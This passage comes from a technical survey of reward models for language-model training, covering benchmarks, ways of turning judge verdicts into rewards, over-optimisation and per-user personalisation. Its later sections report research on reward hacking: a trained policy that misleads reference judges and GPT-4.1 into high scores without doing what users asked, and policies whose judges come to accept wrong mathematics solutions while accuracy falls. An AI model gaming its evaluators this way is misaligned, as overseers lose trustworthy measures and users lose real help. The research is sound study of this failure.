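| RM-R1, from a distilled DeepSeek model | Reasoning | 80.1 | 55.1 | 72.4 | 83.9 | 68.1 |
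| BR-RM | Reasoning | 91.0 | 71.8 | 85.0 | 94.1 | 76.1 |

The two small RM-R1 models trail the scalar Skywork model on RewardBench and RMB. On RM-Bench they match or beat it, mainly because they do better on mathematics and are less swayed by style. Jiao and colleagues report that their own 8-billion-parameter model, BR-RM, has a higher average over the three benchmarks than any scalar model they list, including one with 340 billion parameters.

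BR-RM (for "branch-and-rethink") judges a pair of responses in two turns. In the first, it chooses one to three criteria from a fixed list, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems in each response. In the second, it rereads the responses using these notes and gives a verdict. Reinforcement learning rewards both turns according to the final verdict, with a heavy penalty for leaving out the required structure.

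The second turn accounts for little of BR-RM's lead over RM-R1. A one-turn version of BR-RM averaged 81.6 across the three benchmarks, compared with 82.6 for the full model and 73.9 for the RM-R1 model built from Qwen 2.5. Most of the difference must come from something else, such as BR-RM's newer backbone, Qwen3, or its training data. Adding a third or fourth turn to a 14-billion-parameter version lowered its scores.

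The tables also show that BR-RM took 9.5 seconds per judgement on two H100 graphics processors, while a 7-billion-parameter scalar model took 0.015 seconds.

### How far better data can take a scalar model

The scalar Skywork-Reward-V2 models were trained on the 26 million cleaned pairs described earlier. The table compares two of them with reasoning and hybrid models, using each project's own figures.

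| Model | Type | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model from the LatentRM comparison, 4 billion | Scalar | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | Scalar | 81.6 | 74.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 82.6 | 75.1 |
| LatentRM, two parts of 4 billion | Hybrid | 82.8 | 72.1 |
| J1, 70 billion | Reasoning | 82.7 | 72.9 |

The first two rows are the most informative because both are scalar models built from 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 backbones, though from slightly different versions. The Skywork model had about 600 times as many training examples and scored 5.9 points higher on RM-Bench and 8.9 points higher on PPE Correctness. LatentRM scored 7.1 and 6.3 points higher than the scalar model with less data. Training on much more data therefore improved scores about as much as adding a generator and an analysis.

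Liu, Zeng and colleagues also found no such benefit from changing the loss. Among models that different teams built from the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma backbone, the original Skywork model had the best average score, higher than every variant with a modified loss. They note that this may not hold for other backbones.

These results don't show that reasoning is unnecessary, since none of these projects trained a reasoning model on the 26 million pairs. The pairs also came from many public sources, so fewer of the benchmarks' tasks were new to the Skywork models. That may not matter in practice, because a team that can collect data for a new task doesn't have to rely on generalisation.

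Small differences between scores from different papers mean little, because even the same model's score can vary by several points. Jiao and colleagues report an RM-Bench score of 70.9 for INF-ORM, a scalar model with 70 billion parameters, while Liu, Zeng and colleagues report 75.4.

### Creative writing

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on matters of taste. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in genres from poetry to advertising. It excludes texts with factual or serious grammatical errors and pairs with very different lengths. Trained annotators rated each text for originality, style and emotional effect, and a pair was kept only if at least two of three agreed on the better text. The paper's summary reports 52.7% accuracy for scalar models, hardly better than guessing, and 81.8% for generative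 models that reason.

The second figure comes from one model in one language.

| Model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath RM, 7 billion | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral, 7 billion | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1, 8 billion | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2, 27 billion | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1, distilled DeepSeek, 7 billion | Reasoning | 56.8% | 50.3% |
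| RM-R1, distilled DeepSeek, 14 billion | Reasoning | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1, Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Reasoning | 81.8% | 73.3% |

Over both languages, the three reasoning models average 64.6%, which reduces the gap from 29 points to 12. Without the strongest model, the average falls to 58.1%. All three come from the same project, but the two with 7 billion parameters differ by 25 points in English. Since both reason before they judge, something else must explain most of that difference, perhaps the backbone.

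The scalar average is no more reliable. It comes from four older models, including AceMath RM, which specialises in mathematics. AceMath RM and the Gemma-based Skywork model also have identical English scores in all eight genres, which is almost certainly a copying error. The best scalar model in English, RM-Mistral, does as well as the 14-billion-parameter RM-R1.

Ying and colleagues also tested 14 language models as prompted judges, without reward training. They averaged 53.9%, and the ones that reason at length had no advantage. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao 1.5 Pro, which doesn't reason at length, scored 68.7%. If reasoning helps in judging creative writing, it probably does so only with suitable training.

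### Where reasoning helps

The evidence for reasoning is strongest in mathematics. The LatentRM comparison, the verifier study and the earlier comparison of RRM with DirectJudge each used a single backbone for both kinds of model, and in all three, models that wrote an analysis did better on questions with a definite answer. In tests on long responses, Huang and colleagues also found that generative models did better than most scalar models on mathematical reasoning pairs, where most scalar models reached only about 70% and guessing gives 50%. But two strong scalar models in their table chose the best of four chat or writing responses 78 to 83% of the time, where guessing gives 25%.

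Results on code questions conflict. In the LatentRM comparison, the reasoning model barely beat the scalar one on RM-Bench's code questions and did far worse on PPE's. In Jiao and colleagues' tables, no scalar model scores above 60% on RM-Bench's code questions, while BR-RM scores 77% with 8 billion parameters and 80% with 14 billion. Removing the special code dataset from BR-RM's training lowered its overall RM-Bench score by at most half a point, so that dataset is unlikely to explain the lead, though the backbone might.

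Reward models seem able to judge safety without writing an analysis. The small scalar Skywork model has the highest RM-Bench safety score in the same tables, at 95.7%. In the LatentRM comparison, τ on the safety examples from the familiar data was 0.93 for the scalar model, 0.85 for LatentRM and 0.76 for the reasoning model.

In the only controlled comparison on instruction-following, the scalar model scored 64.1% on PPE, while the three trained models that write analyses scored between 52% and 56%. Those three models had to check a whole list of responses at once, and a judge that checked one response at a time might catch more broken instructions.

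Reasoning modestly improved performance on chat in the LatentRM comparison but did not improve it for the larger RRM. The benchmarks disagree on writing, where *RMGAP* (2026) reports that scalar models still perform well and generative ones get worse.

None of these comparisons excluded an entire kind of task from the training data. LatentRM's training set included mathematics, code and safety, and the verifiers tested on medical and legal exams had been trained on questions about health and law. The results therefore show how well reward models handle new questions and new sources of responses, but are weaker evidence of how well they handle new kinds of task.

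## Using the judgements to train a policy

GRPO needs one number for each response the policy generates. A scalar reward model outputs that number directly. A generative judge may output only which of two responses is better, so developers have to convert its verdicts into numbers. The conversion affects how much compute training takes and what the policy learns.

### The cost of a training step

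*Reasoning over mathematical objects* used 32 prompts per training step, with eight responses to each prompt. The table shows how many judgements different kinds of reward would need at that scale.

| Source of the reward | Judgements for eight responses | Judgements per step |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar model, one score per response | 8 | 256 |
| Pointwise judge, one analysis per response | 8 | 256 |
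| Pairwise judge, every pair | 28 (56 in both orders) | 896 (1,792) |
| Pairwise judge, seven responses against the eighth | 7 (14 in both orders) | 224 (448) |
| Pairwise judge, one knockout tournament | 7 | 224 |
| Listwise judge, all eight together | 1 | 32 |

The judgements also differ in length, from a single number to an analysis of eight responses. If each analysis were as long as J1's, scoring each response separately would take about 90,000 tokens per step, and comparing every pair in both orders would take about 900,000.

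Running a reasoning judge can take as much hardware as training the policy. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 32 GPUs for the policy and another 32 for a judge that scored one response at a time. A 1,200-step run took about 120 hours. With a pairwise judge, training took roughly six times as long on the same hardware.

### From verdicts to rewards

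The simplest reward from pairwise verdicts is the win rate, the share of the other responses that a response beats. A knockout tournament needs fewer comparisons and awards one point per win. The table applies both to the wine-stain responses, assuming the judge always picks the better-ranked response. The figures are the rewards after GRPO has standardised them within the group.

| Response | Scalar scores | Win rates | Knockout, A meets D first | Knockout, A meets B first |
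|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.12 | +1.34 | +1.51 | +1.51 |
| B | +0.82 | +0.45 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| C | −0.67 | −0.45 | −0.90 | +0.30 |
| D | −1.27 | −1.34 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

Win rates preserve the order of the responses but not the gaps between them. The scalar model scored B almost as high as A, yet with win rates B gets only about half as strong a push. If the verdicts contain no cycles, eight responses always get seven wins, six wins and so on down to none, however close they are in quality. Equal spacing does, however, prevent a single extreme score from dominating the group.

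In a knockout, points depend partly on the luck of the draw. If A meets B in the first round, B earns nothing and C, a worse response, earns a point. Repeating the tournament with new draws reduces the effect of luck, but the points still favour the overall winner. Averaged over all possible draws, B would end up at −0.11, so training would make this good response slightly less probable.

Pointwise judges have a different weakness, because GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt when the judge gives all eight responses the same score. Liu and colleagues made such ties rarer by using the probability-weighted average of the possible scores as the reward, like the ordinal models described earlier.

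### Counting wins instead of reading probabilities

Probabilities are less informative when the judge writes an analysis first. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same 40,500 human preferences. It converted the generative model's judgements into rewards by a common method, in which the model compares each response with a single reference response and the reward is the probability of the verdict "this one is better". The generative model was clearly more accurate at picking the better of two responses, but the policies trained with it were only slightly better than those trained with the scalar model.

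The judge's analysis usually determines its verdict, so the verdict probabilities tend to be close to 0 or 1. In a related test with a judge that rated one response at a time, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Two responses of different quality can therefore both beat the reference and earn almost the same reward.

RRC (ranking-based reward construction) counts wins instead of using the probabilities. The first version compares the eight responses with each other, and the second compares each response with eight reference responses that a fixed model wrote in advance. Either version can ask the judge about each pair several times and take the majority verdict. When the majority verdicts form a cycle, the first version looks for a ranking that contradicts as few votes as possible. It accepts the most one-sided comparisons first and skips any that would complete a cycle.

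The table shows results with 8-billion-parameter reward models and a Llama 3.1 policy of the same size. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often another language model prefers the policy's response to a reference answer, with a correction for response length. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems.

| Reward | Judgements per prompt | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH-500 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before reinforcement learning) | – | 27.4 | 38.8 | – |
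| Scalar score | 8 | 33.2 | 42.0 | 8.2 hours |
| Probability of beating one reference | 8 | 35.8 | 41.2 | 10.5 hours |
| Wins among the eight responses | 28 | 38.7 | 46.4 | 13.2 hours |
| Wins against eight references | 64 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 10.6 hours |
| Wins against eight references, eight votes each | 512 | 41.3 | 48.6 | 11.8 hours |

With 805 prompts, the standard error on AlpacaEval 2 is about 1.7 points, which is too large to distinguish between the two ways of counting wins. Both did better than the scalar score. The methods ranked in the same order with a Qwen 2.5 policy.

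Extra computation explains only part of the gain. Using 3-billion-parameter judges, Wang and colleagues gave the single-reference method as many judgements as RRC and took a majority vote. The single-reference method scored 32.8 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.4 for counting wins among the eight responses and 35.8 for counting wins against references. On MATH-500 the scores were much closer (45.2, compared with 45.6 and 46.4).

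The comparison with the scalar model is harder to interpret because the generative model was also trained on the annotators' written explanations, which the scalar model was not trained on. The researchers could easily have converted the scalar scores into ranks to see how much of the improvement came from ranking alone.

Wang and colleagues say that using reference responses takes less computation than comparing every pair. With eight responses to judge, comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons, so references reduce the number only if there are three or fewer. Four references require 32 comparisons, and the paper's default of eight requires 64. The shorter training time must therefore have another cause, perhaps how well the calls ran in parallel. Fixed references also stop being useful if the policy improves so much that every response beats all of them, because equal rewards give GRPO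 no learning signal.

### Tournaments

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested tournaments on long research reports. The policy, a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, searched the web and wrote eight reports per question. A Qwen 2.5 model with 72 billion parameters judged the reports against five to seven criteria that GPT-4o had written for each question. The judge named winners or gave scores without writing an analysis.

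In the simplest design, eight reports are compared in pairs in a three-round knockout tournament. The winner gets three points, the runner-up two, the losing semi-finalists one each and the other four none. The researchers repeat the tournament with new pairings, add up each report's points and rescale the totals to between 0 and 1.

The table gives scores on Deep Research Bench, a set of research questions. The first two score columns use the judge from training. The last score column uses a different judge, a Qwen3 model, on the policies after 600 steps. The first row shows the best score in each column among five pointwise methods, and the average training time of all five.

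| Reward | Judge calls per question | Training time | 600 steps | 1,100 steps | 600 steps, other judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 8 or more | 11.5 hours | 42.8 | 50.7 | 33.5 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 28 | 88.6 hours | 46.3 | 50.6 | 35.5 |
| One tournament | 7 | 59.7 hours | 42.4 | 50.2 | 38.6 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 62.9 hours | 51.0 | 53.0 | 42.0 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.8 hours | 52.3 | 47.8 | 38.7 |
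| Four tournaments | 28 | 73.1 hours | 46.3 | 55.0 | 43.1 |

Yang and colleagues report that tournaments led the strongest alternative by 4.5 points after 1,100 steps, but this figure compares the best of ten tournament designs with the single all-pairs run. The best pointwise method scored slightly higher than all-pairs, so the lead over the strongest alternative was 4.4 points. On average, the ten designs beat all-pairs by only 0.9 points after 600 steps and 1.2 points after 1,100.

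Each design had one training run, and the results are erratic. Three tournaments gave the best policy in the table after 600 steps and the worst after 1,100. On a set of professional health questions, the four tournament rewards scored 51.1 to 52.5, and all-pairs scored 51.7. The evidence that comparing responses works better than rating them separately is stronger than the evidence for any particular tournament.

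The number of calls also predicts training time poorly. One tournament takes seven calls and pointwise scoring takes at least eight, yet training with the tournament took five times as long. Each further tournament added only three to five hours, so most of the difference came from something other than the calls.

After 600 steps, the pointwise policy that the training judge scored highest came from a method that scored each criterion separately. The second judge gave this policy 24.2, the lowest score of all the trained policies. Part of its improvement was evidently specific to the training judge.

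### Ratings, pairs, triplets and scalar scores

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* compares several ways of using one judge. The policy was Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters. A copy of the same model, without further training, judged the policy's responses to 1,000 ordinary chat prompts, writing an analysis each time. The table also includes policies trained on the same prompts using two 8-billion-parameter scalar reward models. The last two columns come from Arena-Hard 2, where GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a strong model.

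| Reward | Judgements for eight responses | AlpacaEval 2 | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before this training) | – | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Scalar, Athene | 8 | 38.0 | 4.3 | 15.8 |
| Scalar, Skywork-Reward-V2 | 8 | 43.0 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Judge, one response at a time | 8 | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Judge, pairs with one reference | 14 | 41.0 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| Judge, every pair | 56 | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
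| Judge, every set of three | 56 | 42.0 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

The pairwise counts include both orders. For the reference, the researchers picked one of the eight responses at random.

More comparisons helped most on the hard prompts, where the margins of error are below one point. On AlpacaEval 2 and creative writing, sets of three did no better than pairs, although each judgement covered more text. The scalar Skywork model nearly matched the pairwise judge on AlpacaEval 2 without generating any text. It did much worse on creative writing, where the other scalar model had the highest score.

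The generative judges had a clearer advantage on mathematics. The same policy trained on 3,000 problems whose answers a simple program cannot check, with rewards from models that did not see the correct answers. The figures are averages over five mathematics competitions.

| Source of the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (policy before this training) | 35.2 |
| Three scalar models, 7 to 8 billion parameters | 29.8 to 36.1 |
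| Qwen3 judge, 1.7 billion | 38.8 |
| Qwen3 judge, 32 billion | 41.9 |
| The same, trained on other models' solutions | 40.4 and 41.1 |
| The same, trained on the policy's own solutions | 43.4 |

A judge no larger than the policy did better than scalar models more than four times its size, which fits the earlier evidence that written analysis helps most in mathematics. Skywork-Reward-V2, the leader on RewardBench 2, raised the average by only 0.8 points. In RewardBench 2's own training experiments, too, the highest-scoring models did not produce the best policies. In the LatentRM comparison, the scalar model's rewards brought little or no gain.

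The last three rows give the figures behind the first section's finding that training the judge helped the policy only when the solutions came from the policy itself. Because a policy's responses change during training, this suggests collecting fresh responses from the policy and training the judge on those.

### When the score rises and the quality falls

In the over-optimisation experiments described in the first section, Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on labels from the "gold" one and fitted curves to the rise and fall of the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves are:

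$$\text{best-of-}N:\; d(\alpha-\beta d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning}:\; d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. Both depend on the method and on the size of the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, best-of-N would reach its highest gold score at d = 5 and lose the whole gain by d = 10. Developers cannot tell when to stop from the smaller model's score alone.

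Those experiments used scalar reward models. Liu and colleagues repeated the design in 2026 to find out whether reasoning judges avoid the problem.

### Reasoning and non-reasoning judges in training

The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. It rated responses from 0 to 9 and so labelled about 164,000 examples, which the researchers used to train smaller Qwen3 judges. The non-reasoning judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score alone. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to reproduce the reference judge's analyses and scores. They then trained with GRPO on the reward

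$$1-\frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81},$$

where s is the reference judge's score and ŝ the smaller judge's. A prediction of 7 for a response that deserved 9 earns 0.95, and an unusable output earns −1. This second stage mainly taught the judges to finish their analyses in the right format.

Each judge was then used to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters on about 117,000 other prompts. The reference judge scored the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts during training.

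The table shows each judge's agreement with the reference judge (100 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance) and the outcome of policy training.

| Judge | Agreement | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion | 87.8 | Rise, then collapse |
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rise, then collapse |
| Reasoning, 4 billion | 85.9 | Keep rising |
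| Reasoning, 8 billion | 89.3 | Keep rising |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, no imitation stage | 85.1 | Rise, then fall |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, no imitation stage | 86.0 | Rise, then fall |

Agreement with the reference judge on a fixed test set did not predict how well a judge worked in training. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed less often than the large non-reasoning judge did, yet only policies trained with the reasoning judge kept improving by the reference judge's scores. The test set contained responses from ordinary language models, so it could not show how a judge would handle the responses a policy finds after hundreds of training steps spent seeking higher reward.

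Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum reward of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from the reference judge fell steeply. With larger judges, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later, but neither a larger judge nor a KL penalty prevented the fall.

Reasoning judges that skipped the stage of imitating the reference judge's analyses led to over-optimisation much like the non-reasoning ones. At 4 billion parameters, skipping that stage lowered agreement by less than one point but reversed the result of policy training. The judge therefore had to learn the reference judge's way of analysing, not just write an analysis.

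The researchers also had the reference judge write a rubric for each prompt and gave these rubrics to the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge. This produced the highest agreement in the table, but the policies still over-optimised, so the rubrics did not substitute for reasoning through the response.

The 8-billion-parameter judge normally wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning per response, and its agreement was 89.3. Two versions were trained on shorter analyses. Agreement fell to 86.0 for the one that wrote about 200 tokens and to 79.9 for the one that wrote about 43. The 43-token version led to the most severe over-optimisation. The 200-token version produced better policies, but on average they were not as good as those trained with the original judge.

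**Pairwise judging.** An 8-billion-parameter judge was also trained to compare two responses, and each response's reward was its win rate against the other seven in its group. The reasoning version agreed with the reference judge 94.8% of the time, and the non-reasoning version 90.0%. A Llama 3.1 policy trained with the reasoning version kept a high score from the reference judge, while one trained with the non-reasoning version over-optimised. The pattern therefore also held when the judge compared responses instead of rating them one at a time, but pairwise training takes so much compute that only one judge size and one policy were tested.

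### What the high scores concealed

The reference judge's scores for policies trained with reasoning judges rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then sharply. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from one of these policies and found that it had learned a consistent way to mislead strong judges. Its responses earned high scores without doing what users had asked.

The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard 2, GPT-4.1 scored the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy at 89.6, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2) and OpenAI's o4-mini (79.8). The policy from the pairwise experiment also relied on misleading responses. It scored 90.8 on creative writing and 86.2 on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. The policies built from Qwen models did not reach this level on Arena-Hard, so the effect depends on the starting model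 as well as the judge.

The researchers rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to warn against these responses, without success. A second judge would not have been a sufficient check either. The responses also misled GPT-4.1, even though it comes from a different model series and compares pairs instead of rating single responses. Reading a sample of the responses exposed the problem.

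The reasoning judges reproduced the reference judge's preferences, including the mistaken ones, well enough for the policies to satisfy both kinds of judge. Imitating the reference judge's analyses may have passed on its weaknesses along with its skill, which would explain why judges trained without this imitation did not lead to the same outcome. The experiment shows that reasoning judges can track a stronger judge for longer, but not that they make policies more useful to people.

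It also casts doubt on other results in this section. RRC and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* use language models to measure progress on chat, and a policy can raise such scores by exploiting the evaluator. The gains on mathematics are more reliable because those tests have answer keys.

### Does a more capable judge prevent this?

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used school mathematics, where an answer key shows exactly when a judge is wrong. Wang trained two Qwen 2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, using GRPO for 150 to 250 steps. The judge received the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer. It answered yes or no without writing an analysis, and the reward rose with its confidence in "yes".

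The table shows how often seven judges accepted wrong solutions from the smaller policy. Each judge used a threshold that had accepted 80% of correct solutions before training.

| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted before training | Accepted in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 45% | 91% |
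| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 43% | 99% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% |

Within each family, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong solutions, but even the best judge ended up accepting almost half of them. Size alone did not predict this rate well across families, since the three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters accepted between 47% and 89% of wrong solutions.

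The policies did not become better at mathematics during this training. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the share of the smaller policy's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, but their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than four points. When the reward came from the answer key instead, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error, so the judge may not have caused its lack of progress.

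Wang also asked whether protection comes from the judge's own ability or from how far it exceeds the policy's. Ability means how reliably the judge scored correct solutions above wrong ones before training. Across the 12 combinations, more capable judges ended up accepting fewer wrong solutions (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation for the gap in ability between judge and policy was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero.

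One planned comparison suggests the same. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a greater size advantage over the smaller policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one, but training with the smaller pair reached the study's main threshold for exploiting the judge 3.5 times sooner. Twelve judge-policy combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally, and the judge was at least as large as the policy in all but one of them.

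*Reasoning over mathematical objects*, by contrast, emphasises the gap between judge and policy. Training a 32-billion-parameter judge improved the 1.7-billion-parameter policy's results, but training a judge of the policy's own size did not. The judges differed both in ability and in their distance from the policy, so either difference could explain the result.

The percentages from Wang's experiments may not hold for reasoning judges and larger policies, because the yes-or-no judges wrote no analysis and the policies were very small. The direction of the results agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that larger non-reasoning judges delayed over-optimisation without stopping it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a policy with 8 billion parameters also misled the reference judge, which had 120 billion parameters and reasoned at length.

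## Adapting a reward model to a new user

People want different things from a response, so even a reward model that no policy could fool would score some responses wrongly for some users. A single shared reward model cannot reflect these differences because it takes only the prompt and the response as input, with no information about the user.

### What happens when people disagree

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, describe two users who read the same pair of responses. One prefers the formal response and the other the casual one. Suppose half of all users side with each, and let g be the formal response's score minus the casual one's. The average Bradley–Terry loss on this pair is

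$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(g)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-g),$$

which is lowest at g = 0. Each choice of the formal response pushes the gap up and each choice of the casual one pushes it down, so training settles where the two scores are equal. A policy that learns from these scores gets no push towards either style. If 60% of users prefer the formal response, the best gap is log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The model then picks the formal response for everyone and is wrong for 40% of them, however much data it learns from.

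A shared reward model predicts choices less accurately when users disagree more often. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a shared model on two simulated users, one who always preferred the more helpful response and one who always preferred the more honest one. It predicted 49.9% of their choices, no better than guessing. On a version of PersonalLLM, another dataset of simulated users, the shared model that Lee and colleagues trained predicted 90.5% of unseen users' choices, so personalisation had much less room to improve accuracy.

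Developers can adapt a reward model to a new user in four main ways, all of which start from a little evidence about that person.

| Approach | What the system makes from a user's choices | Typical number of choices | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| User vector | Weights on shared reward components | 5 to 20 | A fraction of a second per user |
| Choices in the prompt | Nothing; the model rereads them | 4 or 8 | A longer prompt for every response |
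| Adjusted network weights | A small change to the network | 4 | One pass over the choices, or a few training steps |
| Written persona | A description, often with scoring criteria | 3 to 15 | Writing text for each user or each judgement |

### A user vector over shared components

This approach assumes that people care about the same few qualities but weigh them differently. User u's reward for response y to prompt x is a weighted sum of J component scores:

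$$r_u(x,y)=w_{u,1}\,\varphi_1(x,y)+\dots+w_{u,J}\,\varphi_J(x,y)$$

1. Collect choices from many users and record who made each one.
2. Give a scalar reward model J outputs instead of one.
3. Train the components and all the users' weights together, using the Bradley–Terry loss on each user's own choices.
4. For a new user, freeze the components, ask for a few choices and fit only that person's weights.

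Nobody has to define the components in advance. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) call their version PReF in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. They asked GPT-4 to describe the responses that each component scored highest and lowest, and it produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal".

Suppose there are two components, brevity and warmth, and a new user gives brevity a weight of w and warmth a weight of 1 − w. In each pair below, one response is briefer and the other is warmer.

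| Pair | Lead in brevity | Lead in warmth | User picks | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | The briefer | 6w > 3(1 − w), so w > 1/3 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | The warmer | 3w < 6(1 − w), so w < 2/3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | The briefer | 3w > 3(1 − w), so w > 1/2 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | Not yet asked | The briefer wins if w > 0.4 |

After two choices, w could be anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3, so the user could prefer either response in the fourth pair. The third choice narrows the range to between 1/2 and 2/3, and every weight in that range favours the briefer response. Real people are less consistent, so the methods fit the weights that make the observed choices most probable instead of ruling weights out. In this example that weight is w = 0.59, which gives the briefer response in the fourth pair an 87% chance of being chosen.

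The third pair was a good question because it split the remaining range in half. A pair with leads of 6 and 1 would have revealed nothing, since every weight still possible favours the briefer response. PReF applies this principle by showing the user the pair whose outcome is most uncertain given the answers so far. In tests with simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

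Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, using components learned entirely from simulated users. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of responses. PReF learned from the first 15 choices. In the other 15 pairs, the volunteer compared an ordinary GPT-4o response with a personalised version of it. They preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% interval 57% to 77%). Nobody saw responses tailored to a different volunteer, so some of this preference may reflect changes that most people would have liked.

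**LoRe and PAL.** *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing reward model. The simplest version freezes that model and trains only a new final layer, which turns the model's hidden state into component scores. LoRe's weights cannot be negative and must sum to one, as in the example above. PReF allows negative weights, so one formality component can serve both people who like formality and people who dislike it, whereas LoRe would need a second component for informality.

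*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each person as a mixture of a few typical users, or prototypes. One version represents each user as an ideal point in the same space as the responses, and a response scores higher the closer it is to that point. Bose and colleagues point out that PAL's other version is a special case of the weighted sum.

Given ten choices from each unseen user, PAL correctly predicted 91.6% of their preferences between summaries, compared with about 55% for an earlier personalised method. However, these preferences were simulated by a simple rule in which most users preferred the longer summary and the rest preferred the shorter one. A single choice shows which group a user belongs to, so the result is weak evidence that PAL can learn more complicated tastes.

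**Variational methods.** A few choices leave a lot of uncertainty about a person, which a single set of weights doesn't show. Variational preference learning (VPL, 2024) uses an encoder, a network that takes the user's choices and outputs a range of plausible user vectors. The reward model takes a vector from this range as an extra input. Its 2026 successor, the variational reward factorisation (VRF) of Lee and colleagues, combines an encoder with shared components.

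VRF's encoder turns each choice i into an estimate μ_i of the user's position in a preference space, with a variance σ_i² that expresses its uncertainty. It then combines the estimates:

$$\mu_u=\frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2=\frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

If one choice gives a position estimate of 1 with variance 1, and another gives 3 with variance 3, the combined estimate is 1.5 with variance 0.75. The choice with the lower variance counts for more, and each further choice reduces the uncertainty. The components also have positions and variances in this space, and those most like the user get the most weight.

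VRF also makes less confident predictions when a user's components disagree. Suppose two equally weighted components give reward gaps of +4 and −2 between two responses. The average gap is +1, which the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula turns into a 73% chance that the user prefers the first response. VRF lowers this to 62%.

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on unseen users, using the same 0.6-billion-parameter backbone for each. PRISM contains the preferences of real people from many countries, often about values and controversial subjects.

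| Reward model | PersonalLLM (simulated users) | PRISM (real users) |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 90.5% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 86.9% | 58.8% |
| LoRe | 88.6% | 59.7% |
| PAL | 89.3% | 60.8% |
| VRF | 95.1% | 61.6% |

For real people, the best method gained only 1.4 points over no adaptation. On PersonalLLM, all the earlier methods, including PReF at 81.1%, did worse than the shared model. Fitting a person's weights from a few choices can evidently add more error than it removes.

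Shenfeld and colleagues, who developed PReF, compared it with two earlier methods, VPL and PAL, so the scores for those two come from a rival team. Each simulated user had two preferred traits, such as concise or informal responses. The ranking changed with the number of answers per user. With 20 answers, PReF scored 85%, VPL 80% and PAL 61%. With only five, VPL (78%) and PReF (77%) were about equal.

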